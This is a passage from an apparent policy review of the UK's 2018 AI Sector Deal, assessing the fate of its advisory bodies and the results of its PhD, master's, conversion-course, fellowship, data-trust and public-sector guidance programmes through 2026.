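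Camrose's point about speed is stronger, because preparing papers for a committee does take up officials' time. But the Council met quarterly and still produced its foundation-model memo within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In early September 2023, days before the CDEI's board closed, ministers appointed a board for the Frontier AI Taskforce, with members from industry, universities and national security. They evidently still valued a standing group of advisers on frontier safety.

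The closure also left an unfair impression of the Council's work. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked about suggestions that the Council had failed to alert ministers to advances in AI. Camrose rejected them. He said that officials could not have written the white paper in that form without the Council, and that the government owed its members thanks. A DSIT official added that the members' insights had helped to bring about the taskforce, which took over much of ministers' attention.

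Peers found it harder to learn which body was now responsible for ethics. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the AI Safety Institute employed ethicists, and Camrose did not know. An official said that the institute would study harms to society and that Rumman Chowdhury, a former CDEI board member, was closely involved. The institute could therefore examine whether a model manipulates its users, but it was less suited to judging whether a council should use a simple algorithm to allocate housing, the kind of question the CDEI had been set up to consider.

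### Statute, department or committee

A statutory body for AI ethics would have been harder to close, because ministers would have needed Parliament's consent. Most people who replied to the 2018 consultation wanted the CDEI to be statutory, and some wanted it to have the power to demand information. But ministers would have had to find parliamentary time for a bill, and a remit fixed in law in 2019 around online targeting might have fitted foundation models badly. It was sensible to try the CDEI out first, as many respondents had advised, but ministers made a mistake in setting no deadline for the trial, which let each new secretary of state put off the decision.

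A unit inside a department was the better choice for delivering the deal. Civil servants can draft policy, negotiate with other departments and change direction when ministers do. Parliament would gain little from protecting the Office for AI by law, and absorbing the office into a larger directorate did little obvious harm. But such a unit cannot publicly criticise its own minister, so its work needs outside scrutiny.

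An advisory committee can provide that scrutiny cheaply, with members the civil service could not afford to employ, but ministers can ignore it or close it. A pool of individual experts is weaker still, because officials decide whom to consult and on what. The experts may answer those questions well, but they have no regular opportunity to raise their own, and the public sees no minutes.

The CDEI had the strongest case for a statutory basis, because advice on ethics is most useful when ministers would rather not hear it. The AI Council could probably have managed without one if its members had served staggered terms and it had had its own secretariat and a right to a published reply. A determined minister could still have closed the Council, but it would have been difficult to do so merely because all its members' terms had ended.

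### The end of DSIT

DSIT itself lasted less than three and a half years. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it and divided its work. According to the government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute (called the Safety Institute until 2025). A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, would lead on strategy.

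In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the expanded business department would handle AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while DCMS would take digital government, digital skills and responsibility for the Information Commissioner's Office. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would work across the prime minister's office and the business department. The public-sector ethics work that had passed from the CDEI to the Government Digital Service would presumably return with that service to DCMS, which had set up the CDEI in 2018.

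The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, opposed the break-up. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had been able to consider AI alongside other technologies and digital government, and was just recovering from the disruption of its creation. Neither of Narayan's departments would control the Government Digital Service, which housed the government's team of AI developers. Moving AI to the centre of government might give it more political weight, but Dunlop pointed out that the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was last in the Cabinet Office. Nearly two months after the abolition, ministers admitted they had still not allocated a "small number of policy areas", and some staff did not know where they would work.

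## What was delivered in skills, research, data sharing and public services

The deal's PhD centres, conversion courses and fellowships outlasted the AI Council and the Office for AI, and universities filled most of the places that ministers had promised. It is harder to say what those places achieved, because the government published much more about the money than about the results.

### PhD places

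The PhD target changed several times before any student enrolled. Hall and Pesenti had asked for more than 1,000 new PhDs by 2025. Ministers instead promised 1,000 places at any one time, but elsewhere in the deal they mentioned 450 new places. In June 2018 the science minister told Parliament that the first 200 additional PhDs "have already been funded" (Gyimah 2018, *Artificial Intelligence*). Eleven months later, officials wrote that "the first 200 AI PhDs" were about to begin at new centres, but did not say whether these were the same 200.

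In February 2019 the government named those 16 centres for doctoral training, based at 14 universities, which would support 1,000 students over five years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, provided £100 million, companies £78 million and the universities £23 million (Times Higher Education, *UK government names 16 AI doctoral training centres*, 2019). That is about £200,000 per student, half of it from UKRI. Companies had pledged £18 million more than the deal estimated. In October ministers announced the same money and places again as part of a £370 million package (Times Higher Education, *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan*, 2019).

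Centres that take 1,000 students over five years admit about 200 a year, as the deal promised. But if each PhD lasts four years, the centres have only about 800 students at once, so ministers could have reached 1,000 places at once only by also counting publicly funded students elsewhere.

The universities had recruited the last of the five cohorts by December 2023, according to Camrose's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Camrose described the 1,000 PhDs as "already" created, but many of the students were years from finishing, so 1,000 is the number of people who started a PhD. At one of the 16 centres, the last cohort graduates in July 2027 (University of Bristol's *About the Centre*).

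The government also put £117 million into a second round of 12 centres, and industry, universities and other sources contributed another £110 million. Official totals for the two rounds differ, with up to 1,900 students in a 2024 letter to UK Parliament and around 2,000 in a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In January 2020, members of the House of Lords asked how UKRI would report the results of its spending on doctoral training. The science minister, Solloway (2020), replied that UKRI could supply figures on request but that these were not part of its "routine reporting". Five years later, UKRI (2025) hired the consultancy Frontier Economics, the only bidder, to evaluate the engineering research council's AI investments from 2013 to 2029. The final report is due in 2029/30, more than a decade after the first students began.

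### Master's degrees paid for by industry

Companies were supposed to pay for up to 200 new master's places starting in September 2019. The government chose the Institute of Coding, a group of universities and employers, to introduce willing companies to universities, and gave it £394,000 over three years. After talking to industry experts, officials expected the companies to contribute about £5 million.

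The programme missed both figures by a wide margin. *Evaluation of the Industrial Masters in AI (IMAI) programme* (Campbell-Jack, Lillis and colleagues, 2022) reports 55 offers of support in the first year, 52 in the second and at least 17 in the third. In total, 19 companies made about 125 offers, worth an estimated £1.3 million. Only 14 of the first-year offers included a scholarship towards the degree, and the other 41 were for work placements alone.

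Even these numbers probably overstate what the programme added. One company supplied 20 of the first year's offers by continuing an existing arrangement with a university, and it restricted them to its own employees. The Institute of Coding calculated that each pound of public money had brought in £3.30 from industry, but that figure includes money companies would have spent anyway. The evaluators also could not verify the £1.3 million from industry, because it never passed through the Institute.

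The main obstacle was that a company paying for a student's degree cannot make the graduate work for it afterwards, so a competitor may get the benefit. Several companies preferred apprenticeships, because an apprentice is already an employee and large firms already have to pay an apprenticeship levy. Covid-19 also made companies reluctant to commit.

The evaluation was limited. Campbell-Jack and colleagues interviewed 23 people, and only 12 of the 442 companies on the Institute's mailing list answered their survey. The Institute did not have to collect data on students, so the evaluators could not say which students had received the support or whether any went on to work in AI.

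### Conversion courses

The conversion courses attracted far more students than planned. The government provided £13.5 million, with £3.5 million for universities to develop courses and £10 million for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each. The scholarships were for groups underrepresented in the AI workforce, with priority for women, Black students and disabled students. Mellors-Bourne (2024) evaluated the programme for the Office for Students, England's university regulator, using student records from 28 universities, interviews with staff and three surveys. The universities launched more than 30 new courses, most of them within a year and during the pandemic.

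| Year of entry | Enrolment target | Students enrolled | Share from the UK | Scholarships awarded | Share of scholarships to UK students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 605 | 1,393 | 56% | 218 | 82% |
| 2021–22 | 835 | 2,555 | 30% | 293 | 67% |
| 2022–23 | 1,060 | 3,656 | 14% | 441 | 47% |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,604 | 28% | 952 | 61% |

Almost all the growth in student numbers came from abroad, and the number of British students fell in the third year. The government had originally aimed to add 2,500 people to the British AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023. The evaluators could not measure that in time, so they counted graduates instead. The students included 2,129 from the UK. Even if all of them had graduated and found AI jobs, the programme would have needed foreign graduates to stay in Britain to reach 2,500.

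Some foreign graduates stayed, but the evidence is limited. Mellors-Bourne had 265 survey responses on employment from around two months after the courses ended. Of these respondents, 45% had a new job or an offer, 8% had begun a doctorate and 36% were still looking. Most of those in work had jobs related to their course, and nearly all were in Britain. Among British graduates, 73% had started or were about to start a new job or doctorate, compared with 42% of the others. A follow-up survey a year after graduation received only 37 replies.

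In *Artificial Intelligence and ICT*, the minister Bhatti (2024) defended the programme by citing 6,300 enrolments, which he described as "almost three times our targets" and a sign that it was closing the skills gap. Enrolments were about two and a half times the target of 2,500, and they included students who might leave the country as soon as they graduated.

The government restricted the next round of scholarships to students living in the UK. Over the following two years, universities awarded 1,578 of the 1,635 scholarships, and total enrolments since 2020 passed 16,300. In *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), CRAC, the careers research charity that also carried out the first evaluation, compares the 2023–24 entrants with students on similar master's courses outside the programme. Women made up 41% of students on the funded courses, compared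 with 33% on the others. Among UK students, 25% of those on the funded courses were Black, compared with 14% on the others.

The scholarships account for almost all of that difference. Among students on the funded courses who had no scholarship, 36% were women and 15% of those from the UK were Black, close to the figures for other courses. This supports the case for the scholarships, but the gain in diversity could disappear without their funding, which ended at the end of 2024–25. Most universities told CRAC that they would offer very few scholarships in future, and industry was paying for only 12.

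### Fellowships and the Alan Turing Institute

The government put £46 million into the deal's Turing AI Fellowships to keep leading researchers in Britain and attract others from abroad. Research Professional News' *Government announces funding package for research in artificial intelligence and bioscience* named the first five fellows, including Neil Lawrence, who later joined the AI Council. Fifteen mid-career researchers followed in 2020 and five senior ones in 2021. A further £20 million paid for five more senior fellows, which brought the total to 30 by late 2024 (UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*). In October 2026 UKRI announced another 20.

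The government's list gives each fellow's university and project but not their previous employer, so it can't be used to work out how many fellows the scheme brought to Britain. A scheme meant to retain people is also hard to assess, because that requires knowing what the fellows would have done without it.

The fellowships shared a name and, at first, an administrator with the Alan Turing Institute. Hall and Pesenti had wanted the institute to become the national institute for AI, and it added AI to its remit in 2017 (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). It signed research agreements with French and Japanese counterparts, and its staff wrote much of the government's guidance on AI ethics. Independent experts who reviewed its first five years stressed that it needed sustained core funding (UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). David Barber had given the Lords a similar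 warning in 2018. The institute received a multi-year funding settlement in 2024.

Within a year, the institute's managers had cut projects and jobs, and staff had written to the board to say they had lost confidence in the leadership. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on defence and security and hinted that its funding depended on doing so. Staff complained to the Charity Commission in August, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

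A midterm review for UKRI then found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" at the Alan Turing Institute but judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended a single mission focused on national resilience, security and defence, and a return to external scientific advice, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. UKRI wanted a new plan by September 2026. By the end of November, academic reviewers had found the institute on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

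Hall and Pesenti wanted the Alan Turing Institute to coordinate British AI research. The institute has survived, but with a narrower mission in defence and security. That mission is easier for a minister to assess, but it leaves open who should coordinate the research.

### The data trust pilots

The Office for AI and Innovate UK, the public agency for business innovation, paid the Open Data Institute (ODI) to run three data trust pilots in early 2019. Hall and Pesenti had described a data trust as a repeatable set of terms for two organisations, but the ODI examined a legal structure in which an independent steward decides who may use the data.

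The pilots covered three quite different problems:

- Conservation groups considered pooling images and sound recordings, which could train software to recognise illegal animal products or detect poachers.
- Food companies considered sharing figures on waste along the supply chain.
- The London borough of Greenwich considered opening up data from parking spaces and from the heating of council housing.

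In each pilot, the ODI and its partners asked what the data was for, who should control it and what legal form would suit. They found a lot of interest in data trusts and several possible benefits, such as lower costs and a fairer balance between data holders and users. But the ODI's lawyers concluded that trust law was the wrong basis for a data trust. Solloway reported that they preferred a contract or, where membership and purposes might change, a company. Sue McLean had warned in 2017 that the word "trust" would cause legal confusion, and the pilots confirmed this.

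The government funded only scoping and co-design, so the pilots ended there, and the ODI published its findings in April 2019, a few months after starting. The next step would have been to set up a trust and run it with real data. Without that step, the pilots could not show whether data holders would share more, or whether a second trust would be cheaper to set up than the first. In May 2019 officials said they looked forward to "the work on data trusts being taken forward", but did not say who would do it or how it would be funded.

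In 2021 the UK government listed the pilots among the deal's achievements, describing them as "tackling illegal wildlife trade, reducing food waste, and improving public services", although these were the pilots' subjects rather than their results.

### Guidance for public bodies and businesses

The review's request for a framework for explaining AI decisions led to one of the deal's clearest results. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute published a draft in December 2019 and the final, non-binding guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in 2020. Under it, organisations should be transparent and accountable, consider the context and reflect on the effects of their systems. It also distinguishes several kinds of explanation, since a person refused a loan might want to know the reasons for the decision, who was responsible for it or whether the system treated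 people fairly. McLean had doubted that a single framework could suit very different uses, and the guidance partly addresses this by having organisations choose which explanation to give first according to the context.

In 2019 the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service published a guide to using AI in the public sector, with a section on ethics and safety by the Turing Institute. Guidelines on buying AI followed in June 2020, developed with the World Economic Forum and tested in the business department. Solloway told peers that the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, wanted the ethics guide "promoted extensively". She offered this as praise, but it also suggests that too few officials knew about the guide.

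Public bodies received advice about AI sooner than they put it to use. The £20 million GovTech fund invited companies to work on 15 public-sector problems, and by August 2020 most of the projects had completed only a three-month prototype stage. When the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, 37% said they had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. The survey had no baseline and covered all government AI, so it cannot show whether the deal's guides sped up adoption or made it safer.

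### The government's progress reports

Officials published progress reports in May 2019 and May 2021. Both mostly list launches, appointments and sums of money. In 2021 officials listed 18 companies that had supported master's students but did not say how many students. They also included "1,000 new PhDs over five years" when the centres training them had taken in only two cohorts. Some entries had little to do with the original deal, such as a £210 million computing centre that the government and IBM were setting up in north-west England.

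The House of Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of earlier committees, wrote to ministers in January 2020 with detailed questions about the 2018 recommendations. Solloway replied in August that companies had created just over 70 master's places and that trust law did not suit data trusts. Neither fact appeared in the 2021 list. In a report that December, the committee warned the government against complacency.

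In the 2019 progress report, the UK government also cited growth in the industry. Venture investment in British AI had risen almost sixfold in five years, and British AI companies had raised nearly twice as much in 2018 as those of France and Germany combined. The figures came from Tech Nation, which the deal was helping to fund. The deal was also in place for only the last eight months of 2018, so it could not have caused most of a five-year rise. Officials also cited Britain's strong ranking for open data, but that ranking dated from 2017, before the deal began.

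Later growth in the number of AI companies is also hard to attribute to the deal. Studies for the government counted 3,170 AI companies in 2022 and more than 5,800 in 2024, but investors were putting money into AI worldwide, particularly after ChatGPT appeared, and more firms began to describe themselves as AI companies. The deal's timetable also makes a large early effect unlikely, since the first conversion course graduates left university in late 2021 and a student who began a PhD in autumn 2019 would not normally have finished until 2023.

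Evaluators can hardly estimate how the industry would have grown without a national package, because they have no comparable case, but they can make such estimates for individual programmes. For example, Tech Nation's scheme for AI companies took 29 firms in its first year and 32 in its second, and an evaluator could have compared them with applicants that narrowly missed a place. CRAC's comparison of master's courses shows that such work is possible at modest cost, though that comparison began only in the programme's second phase.

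### What later governments kept

Boris Johnson's government abandoned the 2017 Industrial Strategy in March 2021 but retained much of its AI programme. The National AI Strategy that September continued support for the fellowships, doctoral centres and conversion courses. The AI Council had wanted far more, calling in its Roadmap for a ten-year skills programme and arguing that demand could justify five to ten times as many graduate places as Hall and Pesenti had proposed.

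Keir Starmer's government returned to many of the same subjects in the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, though often with a different method. It stopped expecting companies to pay for most master's students and created the Spärck AI scholarships, which cover tuition and living costs for hundreds of students at nine universities. It set aside over £100 million for a National Data Library to make public-sector datasets available, and joined the Wellcome Trust in committing up to £600 million to a single point of access to health data. Both data projects rely on central public services rather than agreements that organisations negotiate themselves.

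Ministers also improved how they reported progress. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a one-year update, they said they had met 38 of the plan's 50 commitments, and they set up a public dashboard to track each commitment. They still tended to count activity rather than results. The main skills achievement in the update was delivering more than a million free AI courses, but that figure doesn't show how many people took the courses or what they learned.

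In June 2025 the government published its Modern Industrial Strategy and withdrew the AI Sector Deal as a statement of policy. The second round of doctoral centres was then in its first year, with four more cohorts to recruit.
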